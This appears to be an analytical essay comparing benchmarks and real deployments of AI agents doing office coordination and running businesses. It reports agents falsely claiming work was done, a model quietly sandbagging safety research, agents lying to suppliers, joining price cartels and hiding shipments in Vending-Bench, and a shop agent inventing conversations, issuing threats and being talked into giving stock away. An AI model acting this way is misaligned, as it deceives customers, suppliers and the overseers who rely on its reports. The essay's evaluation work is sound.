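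Fable 5.2 did surprisingly well for a model that in November fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. One likely reason is that ORGWorld's routine duties follow written procedures and have outcomes a program can check, whereas Epoch AI's staff were judging reports and charts.

### How a day goes wrong

This example turns the coordinator's week into a single ORGWorld day. It is invented, but its first three mistakes resemble ones researchers recorded in related tests.

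*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) reports that agents in a simulated software company didn't follow up questions that colleagues had put off. The same failure could occur when an agent is handling a licence renewal and needs HR to confirm who has left the company. A colleague in HR promises an answer after lunch, but the agent never goes back for it, so the licence count isn't settled.

In the AutoBuddy tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 shared a document with one person but left out the three external contacts who needed it. An agent could make a similar mistake when the IT department delays new starters' laptops. It might move the induction and tell their managers but forget the outside trainer.

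On one AutoBuddy task, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the failed computing jobs correctly but received no credit because it posted the list in chat when the request had specified email.

At four, the agent tells Harlow that the renewal is confirmed, but the finance director hasn't approved it, and the handbook forbids confirming a purchase without approval. The agent would fail the day for this even if it had done everything else perfectly.

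A manager could fix the first three mistakes in a few minutes the next morning, while the fourth could commit the company to paying for eighteen licences that nobody uses. Any one of the four would make the day count as a failure. The share of solved days therefore doesn't show how much harm an agent does on the days it fails, and an employer would need to know that before leaving it unsupervised.

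### From one day to a week

An agent that solves 69.6% of days, with each day independent of the others, gets through five days without a fault about 16% of the time:

$$0.696^5 \approx 0.16$$

For Gemini 4 Carbon the figure is 5%.

The true figure for a particular employer could be much higher. Each ORGWorld day is set in a different company, but an employee spends the whole week in the same one, and some companies will suit the agent better than others. Suppose it solves 95% of days in half of all companies and 44% in the rest. Its average is still about 70%, but the average chance of a faultless week rises to 40%. Most of those weeks occur in the companies that suit it, where 77% of weeks are faultless.

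The figure could also be lower in a real office. Each simulated day is the only one in its company, so the agent never has to work with its own earlier mistakes. In a real office, a wrong licence count entered on Tuesday is still in the spreadsheet on Thursday, and if the agent forgets a request on Monday, someone may complain on Wednesday, which adds to that day's work.

Agents could make fewer mistakes with experience, since an agent that stays in one company can write down who approves what and which colleagues need reminding. Some models have learned to use notes in this way in a board game. ORGWorld can't show whether they would do so in an office, because the test would have to cover several consecutive days in the same company.

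### Requirements spread over 26 colleagues

SWE-CoWork focuses on one part of the coordinator's difficulty, which is that other people know what the work requires. It contains 101 programming assignments, each in a different real code repository. The agent starts with a brief handover note and must collect the requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues. Each colleague has particular responsibilities and knows only part of what is needed, and some of the evidence conflicts.

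The benchmark grades the finished software with tests that the agent can't see. Its main measure is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the software passes. These tests fail on the original software and should pass once the agent has made the right changes. Xuan evaluated eleven models. The top two passed about 63% of these tests but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, identifies them as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

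To test whether the agents' results were due to missing information, Xuan gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but did not complete a larger share of the assignments.

If failures were independent, an agent that improved its pass rate on each of six tests from 63% to 79% would go from completing 6% of assignments to completing 24%. Xuan saw no such rise, so nearly every assignment must have contained something that these models got wrong even with all the requirements in front of them. A missing requirement limits how often an agent can succeed, as the theory of underspecified tasks predicts, but supplying it doesn't help an agent that is failing for another reason.

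In the agents' records, Claude Opus 5.5 first asked the right colleague about a requirement 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Even when agents obtained a requirement, they sometimes implemented only part of it.

They also lost track of what they had finished. Of the requirements that agents reported as completed, 31% failed their tests, and a manager couldn't tell which ones without checking them all. In software, a program can do much of that checking, but the coordinator's manager would have to open the purchasing system and read the emails, which would take up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

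Faisal compares this with an evaluation by the payments company Stripe, in which coding agents built payment integrations. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### Finding work that nobody assigned

SWE-CoWork starts the agent with an assignment, but in AutoBuddy the agent has to work out for itself what an employee owes other people. AutoBuddy covers six months at a simulated company, with 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees.

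Chen and colleagues generate the company's events first and derive the tasks from them. In their example, three training runs finish at an AI laboratory, where staff may compare only runs that used the same data. Run B has the best result but used more data, so the correct decision is to promote Run A. A program works out this answer from the company's records and hides it from the agent. The agent sees the evidence and a colleague's request, mixed in with a large amount of irrelevant mail, chat and files.

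The agent first lists the tasks it has found. It then carries out each one that is real in a fresh session, with permission to send messages, edit documents and change business records. A program compares the workspace before and after the work, so the agent gets no credit for just saying it is done.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 17 models, found 95% of the tasks and scored an average of 0.74 out of 1 on those it carried out, for an overall score of 0.70. Weaker models found far fewer tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120, while the five strongest models missed between three and nine. Agents rarely overlooked everything an employee had to do that day. About 80% of the missed tasks fell on days when the agent had found other tasks for the same person.

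Across all the models, the tasks that agents found and attempted ended as follows.

| Outcome | Share of 4,943 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 49.8% |
| Stopped to ask or reported being blocked | 17.9% |
| Right target, but wrong or incomplete content | 15.0% |
| Wrong record, audience or channel | 10.2% |
| Claimed completion without a change that could be graded | 5.3% |
| Misjudged whether the question had an answer, or used the wrong format | 1.9% |

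The strongest models had the most trouble with business systems, where the agent has to apply a policy and change only the records it covers. These tasks make up about 40% of the total but account for about half the credit the top five models lost. The most common failure was stopping to ask. Two requests about the same account often arrived on the same day, and agents mistook these separate jobs for conflicting rules.

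An agent's skill at finding work is only loosely related to its skill at doing it. Grok 4.7 came fourth overall even though it treated 88% of the closed requests on its lists as still open. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came third with a barely higher score, made this mistake with 9%. These mistakes did not lower Grok's overall score because the benchmark runs only the real tasks. In an office, the agent would ask the finance director again for an approval given last week, and after a few such requests the director might stop reading its messages. For an employer, the gap between these two models is therefore probably larger than the gap in their scores.

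### Forty-six tasks in one session

A coordinator rarely finishes one task before starting the next. Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *CORPGEN*, tested how this affects agents by giving them up to 46 office tasks to switch between in one session. Each task takes 10 to 30 steps or more, and one task can depend on another. The session lasts six hours, according to Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*.

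Three agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface worked first with a quarter of the load and then with the full load. The task counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent | Completed out of 12 tasks | Completed out of 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% (1) | 4.3% (2) |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 16.7% (2) | 8.7% (4) |
| Hierarchical agent | 25.0% (3) | 14.1% (6 or 7) |

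The counts suggest a milder drop than the catastrophic one Jaye and colleagues describe. Each agent completed about twice as many tasks under the full load as under the lighter one, out of nearly four times as many. At the lighter load, one more success or failure would have changed the completion rate by eight points. If the session lasted six hours at both loads, the agents also had much less time for each task under the full load. The completion rate fell for all three agents, so crowding probably does harm their performance, but the size of the effect can't be determined from these numbers.

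The proposed causes are plausible. Every unfinished task takes up space in the context window. The agent can confuse details of different tasks, so an agent told to update "the Q4 spreadsheet" may open the wrong one. A report may depend on data that a colleague has yet to provide. And after each step, the agent has to decide again which of dozens of tasks matters most.

CORPGEN is a scaffold designed to address these problems. It breaks monthly goals into daily plans, and the agent picks its next action from the day's plan. Separate helper agents handle complicated jobs and return only the result, which keeps the details out of the main agent's context. The scaffold also stores plans and summaries outside the context window and retrieves them when needed. With CORPGEN, completion at full load rose from 4.3% to 15.2%, or from two tasks to seven. The largest gain came from saving records of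 successful work for the agent to reuse.

Even the improved rate would be useless to an employer. But these agents are much older than the leading models in ORGWorld, where Fable 5.2 usually kept up with both its routine duties and a project for a whole simulated day. Having many tasks open at once is clearly less of an obstacle now than it was for computer-use-preview.

### A company that existed before the task

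Most tests of office work give the agent a folder of files that an expert selected for the task, whereas a new employee gets access to the shared drive. WorkWorlds measures how much difference this makes.

Its researchers reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, PharmaCo, from records that a real company donated. They rewrote the records so that nobody could identify the original products or people. The tester chooses a version of the company's materials, a date and an employee's position, which determine what the agent can see and change. For example, an agent in a manufacturing position can see 775 files, but not its colleagues' confidential ones.

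Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life. For every task, each expert also picked the files they would have supplied in an ordinary benchmark, typically nine. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then attempted the tasks both with the experts' selections and with everything the employee could see.

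| | Experts' selection | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric requirements met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Requirements for which the agent read sufficient evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Requirements met when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents did 8.7 percentage points worse when they had to search hundreds of files than when they were given nine (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). They did worse only because they more often failed to find the evidence they needed, although they read nearly twice as many files. Agents that found the right evidence used it equally well in both conditions. The overall loss is modest, and better search tools might reduce it. The difference varied widely between tasks. With the full set of files, agents did 27 points worse on the supplier audit but 13 points better on another task.

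Scores also depended on which expert selected the files. Using the other expert's selection for the same task changed the score by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst models. A small difference between two models on a test with pre-selected files may therefore reflect the expert's choices.

WorkWorlds measures how much clutter hinders agents, but not how they cope when the information they need was never in the files. Independent reviewers checked that the employee could find enough evidence for every requirement, and the researchers filled any gaps. If only an engineer who had since left knew the answer, this process would have added the missing information.

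### The same workflow twenty times

An agent that completes a workflow once may fail at it the next time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 simulated business workflows, and runs each workflow 20 times to measure consistency. The repeated runs allow direct estimates of pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts.

Twenty runs are enough to expose an agent that only looks dependable. If it succeeds in 18 of them, its estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row is 55%. But twenty runs are too few to show that an agent is reliable enough for payroll. Even an agent that succeeds in all 20 could fail up to 14% of the time (the 95% confidence limit), or about seven times a year on a weekly payroll.

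For 477 of the workflows, the score depends only on the final state of the records and any side effects. This makes scoring strict and repeatable, but an agent can still pass if it updates a record correctly and then tells the user something false about it. The benchmark also leaves out workflows with more than one defensible outcome, and judging such cases is a good part of a coordinator's job.

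Some failures in AutoBuddy seem to be consistent across repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues ran every model three times. On three tasks that involved summarising a list of risks, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask for more material every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts.

### Work that is reported as done

Mistakes do more damage when the agent reports success. In the delegation formula, a false report lowers the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and that chance is lowest when nobody planned to check. If an agent falsely reports that it has given Harlow notice, the coordinator's manager will probably not look at the contract again before midnight.

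The rate of such reports varies greatly between models. In AutoBuddy, 27.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's attempts ended with a claim of completion but no change that could be graded, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 14.8%. Some of these reports may be honest mistakes. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini cited its own reply in an older, closed conversation as proof that it had finished. When the agents listed tasks, 99.6% of the records they cited as evidence existed.

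Other findings are harder to explain as confusion. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that shows large differences in how often models cheat on tasks. A month earlier, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Safety research is a special case, and the finding doesn't mean that Astra also neglects routine work such as keeping licence registers. But a manager who leaves an agent unattended relies on it to report its own shortcomings, and the OpenAI case shows that even a very capable model may not do so.

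Checking the records directly helps because it doesn't depend on the agent's account. AutoBuddy and ThinkingBox do this, and a company could do the same for simple events, such as whether an email was sent or a record changed. It is harder to automate a check that the email's content was right.

### What simulated companies leave out

The language models that play colleagues in these tests don't get tired of reminders, hold grudges or share useful information in casual conversation. In SWE-CoWork, the benchmark's designers control how cooperative each colleague is, and in ThinkingBox the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, plays every user. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a simulated company of 11 agents in six departments, and lists human preferences, informal communication norms and incomplete records among the things the simulation leaves out.

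The way a simulated workplace handles questions can distort an agent's score in either direction. If simulated colleagues always reply politely, an agent can keep asking questions. Real colleagues would lose time answering, so the test overrates agents that ask too much. AutoBuddy has the opposite bias because it penalises agents for stopping to ask.

Generated companies are also more orderly than real ones. *OfficeTown* (2026), which uses language models to simulate whole organisations, describes its results as examples rather than authoritative representations, and proposes checking simulated work against real professional practice. PharmaCo is closer to a real company because it is based on one's records, but it supplied only eight tasks.

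A more fundamental problem is that a program can grade a task only if the task has a known answer. AutoBuddy automatically checks that every request states what its correct outcome depends on, such as the recipients or the document to update. ORGWorld uses expert review and solvability checks. These checks are fair to the agents, but they remove the most ambiguous part of office work. The manager who wrote "can you sort the Harlow renewal" hadn't decided what sorting it meant, and perhaps couldn't have said which outcome was correct until the coordinator proposed one. Barres and colleagues counted a benchmark as organisational if its title or abstract placed the agent in a workplace or among people whose roles or interests mattered, so a benchmark can meet their definition even if every task in it has one correct answer.

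Agents' scores in simulations may also rise faster than their performance in real offices. OfficeTown reports that training on its generated work improved models' results on other benchmarks. AI companies can generate as much of this work as they want, and a model trained in thousands of simulated companies may learn habits that suit simulated colleagues better than real ones. Some of these habits, such as going back to unanswered questions, would also be useful in real offices.

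All-or-nothing scoring, by contrast, may make agents look worse than they are. If an ORGWorld day contained 20 duties, a person who got 99% of them right would solve 82% of days and have a faultless week 37% of the time. A person who got 98% right would solve 67% of days, slightly fewer than Fable 5.2. Few managers would call either person unreliable, because people apologise, correct their mistakes and carry on.

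It is not known whether people would do this well. Wong's main results compare 18 models and give no score for people. AutoBuddy and WorkWorlds also compare models, and their experts and reviewers checked the tasks but did not attempt the work under the same conditions. *OSWorld 2.0* measured how long its tasks take people, but that doesn't show how many of them a person would complete under its strict rules. Without a human baseline, 69.6% could be well below an ordinary employee's score or above it. One experienced administrator would need about 504 hours to work through all 56 ORGWorld days in real time, less than a tenth of the hours professionals spent on the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

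## Agents running a business in year-long simulations and in real shops

In a business simulation, an agent's mistakes carry over from one day to the next, unlike in ORGWorld, where the agent starts each day in a different company. If the agent orders too many crisps in March, they are still in the storeroom in April, and it has less money for drinks. These simulations typically last a year or more. The agent doesn't have to produce a finished report or project, so its score is the money in the bank at the end.

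The consequences of a decision can also arrive late. A company that cuts customer support saves money at once but loses customers only when their subscriptions come up for renewal. By then the decision may no longer be in the agent's context.

Scoring an agent by the money it makes is more forgiving than scoring it on all-or-nothing success. An agent that forgets to reorder drinks loses a few days' sales, and one good deal with a supplier can make up for dozens of such lapses. An annual profit is therefore good evidence that an agent copes overall but weak evidence that it performs any particular duty dependably, such as running the payroll every week.

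### A year with one vending machine

The best-known simulation of this kind is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. Models had to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees for a simulated vending machine. Each of these tasks is easy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some went off on long tangents, which the paper calls "meltdown" loops, and rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause them.

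The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, orders by email and moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

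Andon Labs averages the final balance over five runs, or six for the models it added in September 2026. Its report on those models, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), also describes how they behaved. Some of that behaviour comes from a version of the test where several agents compete at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
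| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Opus 5 finished only $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, while Andon Labs gives a spread of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,074 for Astra. The breakdowns seen in 2025 are now much less of a problem. The top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of deterioration, and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

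The agents still fail to earn most of the money available. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's balance. That figure is an estimate, not a measurement of people running the simulated machine. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

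Skill at other professional work doesn't reliably carry over to running a business. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on Epoch AI's own tasks in October but averaged only $5,422 here, and Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor.

### Profits from lying

Claude Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00 for each soda, when it was paying $1.35. It had asked its current supplier for the $1.00 price, and the supplier had refused. The competitor matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's price list. Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up.

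The competitive version of the simulation has also produced price-fixing. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a round against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. In a real market, a company could face a large fine for such an agreement even if nobody kept to it.

The agents are told that only the bank balance counts, which probably encourages some of this. But lying isn't necessary for a high score, since Astra came first without it. It's also hard to know how much the lies would earn outside the simulation, because language models play the suppliers, and a real wholesaler might ask to see the rival's invoice. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object in *CEO-BENCH* that a simulated supplier can reward promises that would be unrealistic in actual business.

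An agent handling the Harlow renewal could get a discount in the same way, by inventing a competitor's offer, and the company's accounts would show the saving but not the lie.

### A start-up with clients it can't trust

An agent running a vending machine gets quick feedback, since a bad price reduces the next day's sales. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that the agent learns much later whether a decision was good. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, with $200,000, a fixed staff of eight and contracts on offer from six clients. It chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and pays salaries that rise with every contract the company completes. Working repeatedly for the same client builds trust, which can cut the work on that client's later contracts by up to half.

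About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35% of the advertised fee, or $2,800 on an $8,000 contract, and damages the company's standing. Nothing marks these clients as dishonest, so the agent has to identify them from its own failures. It also sees only the last 20 turns of its history, so it must keep anything it needs for longer in a notes file.

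He and colleagues ran 12 models, all now several releases old, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million at the end of the year, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Only these three consistently finished above their starting capital, though two others made a profit on average. Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy, nearly half of which He and colleagues attribute to the trap clients. GLM-5 finished with almost as much as Opus 4.6 but cost about $8 a run instead of $86.

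The instructions warned the agents that some clients were unreliable and told them to check for patterns of failure, but two-thirds of the runs never produced a list of clients to avoid.

He and colleagues found that using the notes file was the strongest predictor of success. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had usually identified the bad clients by the 25th turn. This is a correlation across only 12 models, and a better model may both take more notes and run the company better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but still lost about half its money on average.

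Sonnet failed to act on what it had written. In one run, it made a rule to take one contract at a time but accepted four on the next turn, and it averaged about seven open contracts over the run. Staff who work on several contracts progress more slowly on each, so it missed many deadlines. This was partly due to the test's instructions, which advise running several contracts at once where possible. Grok 4.20 also diagnosed its situation correctly and wrote that it had a month's money left. Later, with six days' money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose work it had never finished on time.

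This result is uncomfortable for anyone who supervises an agent by reading its notes. The coordinator's colleague could find "check Harlow's notice period" in the handover file and reasonably assume that the agent would check it.

### Five hundred days in charge of a software company

CEO-Bench gives the agent far more to decide. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and the simulation ends early if the company's cash falls below zero. The agent's 34 tools cover prices, advertising, product development, server capacity, customer support and negotiations with large clients. A single agent makes all these decisions, whereas MiniCorp divides them among a team.

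The agent can't see whether customers are satisfied or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from complaints on a simulated social network and from a business database of 19 tables, for which it writes its own queries. There are 26 groups of customers with different tastes, some of which the agent discovers only by paying for market research. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations, and the economy goes through booms and slumps. Nearly all outcomes follow fixed mathematical rules, so the agent can't change them by persuasion. At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold clears the agent's history and leaves only its instructions and a memory file.

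Chen, Narasimhan and Liu tested 16 models three times each. Their results include these:

| | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
| Simple program with fixed rules | – | $15.76 million |

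The other 11 models all finished their best run with less than $100,000 or went bankrupt every time.

Reporting only the best of three runs makes erratic models look more reliable than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. An investor who had funded all three companies would have turned $3 million into $11.3 million, but most business owners have only one company. A strong position partway through a run doesn't guarantee a good result either. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point in one run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

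The benchmark's website, *CEO-Bench* (2026), notes that one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 took over some requests in the other two. The run listed in the table as a bankruptcy may therefore have been a refusal, and the $12.63 million may be partly Opus 4.8's work.

The program, which uses no language model, beat every agent. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The researchers tried many settings of these rules and reported the best one, so the program had the benefit of hindsight, while each agent had to find a workable strategy as it went. Still, the result suggests that the simulation does not demand constant adaptation, since a company could do very well by choosing sensible customers early and leaving prices alone.

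Final cash is also an odd way to score a company, because it doesn't count the customers the company still has. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, then collected what it could and had no customers left by the middle of its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. An owner could sell Fable 5's company as a going concern, but would have little to sell in the other two cases.

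The stronger models forecast their cash more accurately in the first weeks and spent more of their advertising budget on the channels that worked. They also aimed product improvements at particular customers. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money this way, and Grok 4.20 spent only 11%. The comparison includes too few models to establish what made the better runs better.

When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tried still ended with less than it started with, so length alone doesn't explain the agents' losses, although 50 days may be too short for a new company to recover the cost of finding customers. They also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse than in a minimal scaffold. The researchers suspect the cause was these products' instructions, which were written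 for software engineering.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the company's chat system. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop and also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so the shop was partly a simulation.

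Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and pricing them below what it had paid.

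Employees also easily persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, reduce prices after the fact and give some goods away. When one employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting at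 which security had explained everything as a prank, and returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could fix most of the failures. It also concluded that AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon.

### Better results after many changes

The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end, and that the business had expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what each item had cost, look up prices in a web browser, keep customer records, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering.

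It also got a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the entire price of a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite Seymour, and notes that Seymour used the same underlying model as Claudius and so shared many of its blind spots.

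Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to procedures. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which led it to quote higher prices and longer delivery times that were more realistic. Better instructions also helped. A second agent that handled only custom merchandise helped too, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

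These are informed judgments, but the project can't confirm them. Within a few months, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions, the product range, the locations and the management. Staff also grew tired of asking for deals. Any of these changes could explain the fall in discounts. Anthropic could have learned more by giving one machine a boss and another none, as experiments on supervising agents do.

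Some weaknesses remained. Claudius and Seymour were about to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January when an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the new boss's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive.

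Anthropic then invited reporters at the Wall Street Journal to test both versions of the system in their newsroom. They persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) states that the machine went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole stock. The reporters were trying to break it, so this is a poor estimate of how it would do in an ordinary office, but a shop open to the public could also get customers who try to manipulate it.

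### A café and a boutique

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000 and put Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. According to Fortune (2026), Mona also screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. Baristas did the catering and took instructions over Slack.

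By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its budget, according to an Associated Press report cited in Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the spending was the one-off cost of opening, so the figures don't show whether the café would lose money in a normal month. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more favourable about the café's first two weeks.

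Mona had more trouble with the daily routine than with the permits. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's limited context window, because Mona can't take earlier orders into account once they drop out of it. That would explain why Mona bought too much of something useful, but not why it bought canned tomatoes, which no dish on the menu contained.

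Andon Labs' other large project is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude. It sells books, prints, games, candles and clothes. Il Sole 24 Ore reports a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. Thirteen days after the shop opened, *On Running a Real Business*, a page on its website in Luna's voice, described growing revenue, agreements with local artists and a book club, but noted that novelty brings people in only once. By September, Slashdot's summary of a visit by SFGate described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs, which would make its losses an advertising cost.

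In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it. Similarly, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sound rule in YC-Bench and then did not follow it. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, the case also illustrates how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. Managers have to notice problems such as repeated lateness without being asked.

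KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reports that the dismissal alarmed some advocates, who fear an age of "robo-bosses". But Luna had less authority than the headlines implied. Pandey reports that it issued warnings and recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

### Generous shopkeepers and unpaid helpers

Agents were too ruthless in simulation and too generous in the real shops. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and refused refunds. In the office shop, earlier Claude models gave away stock and tripled refunds. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius, the shop agent, behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Newer models may be tougher, but the situations also differed. The office customers were friendly colleagues who had months to find out what worked on the agent, while the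 simulated agent had instructions that only its balance counted. An employer therefore can't assume that an agent will have the same faults at work as in a simulation.

The plainest difference between the simulations and the real shops is physical work. An agent in Vending-Bench 2 restocks its machine by calling a tool, while in the shops people carry the boxes, make the coffee and stand behind the counter. Fortune reports that Andon Market has two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. At $25 an hour, they would cost about $104,000 a year, which is more than Luna's whole budget, so any claim about the shop's profit depends on who pays them.

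Supervision is harder to count. Claudius had no access to a payment system in the second phase, so a person checked every purchase. Other people stopped the onion contract, took the company back from Mihir and bought the laser-etching machine that made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents needed a great deal of human support but does not report what it cost. Andon Labs has charged its agents for some help. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, states that the company may help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

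Even a little human help can use up a small business's profit. GPT-6 Astra, the best simulated shopkeeper, turned $500 into $15,515 in a year and cost $810 to run, which leaves a profit of about $39 a day. At $40 an hour, that would pay for a little under an hour of human work a day, including time spent restocking the machine.

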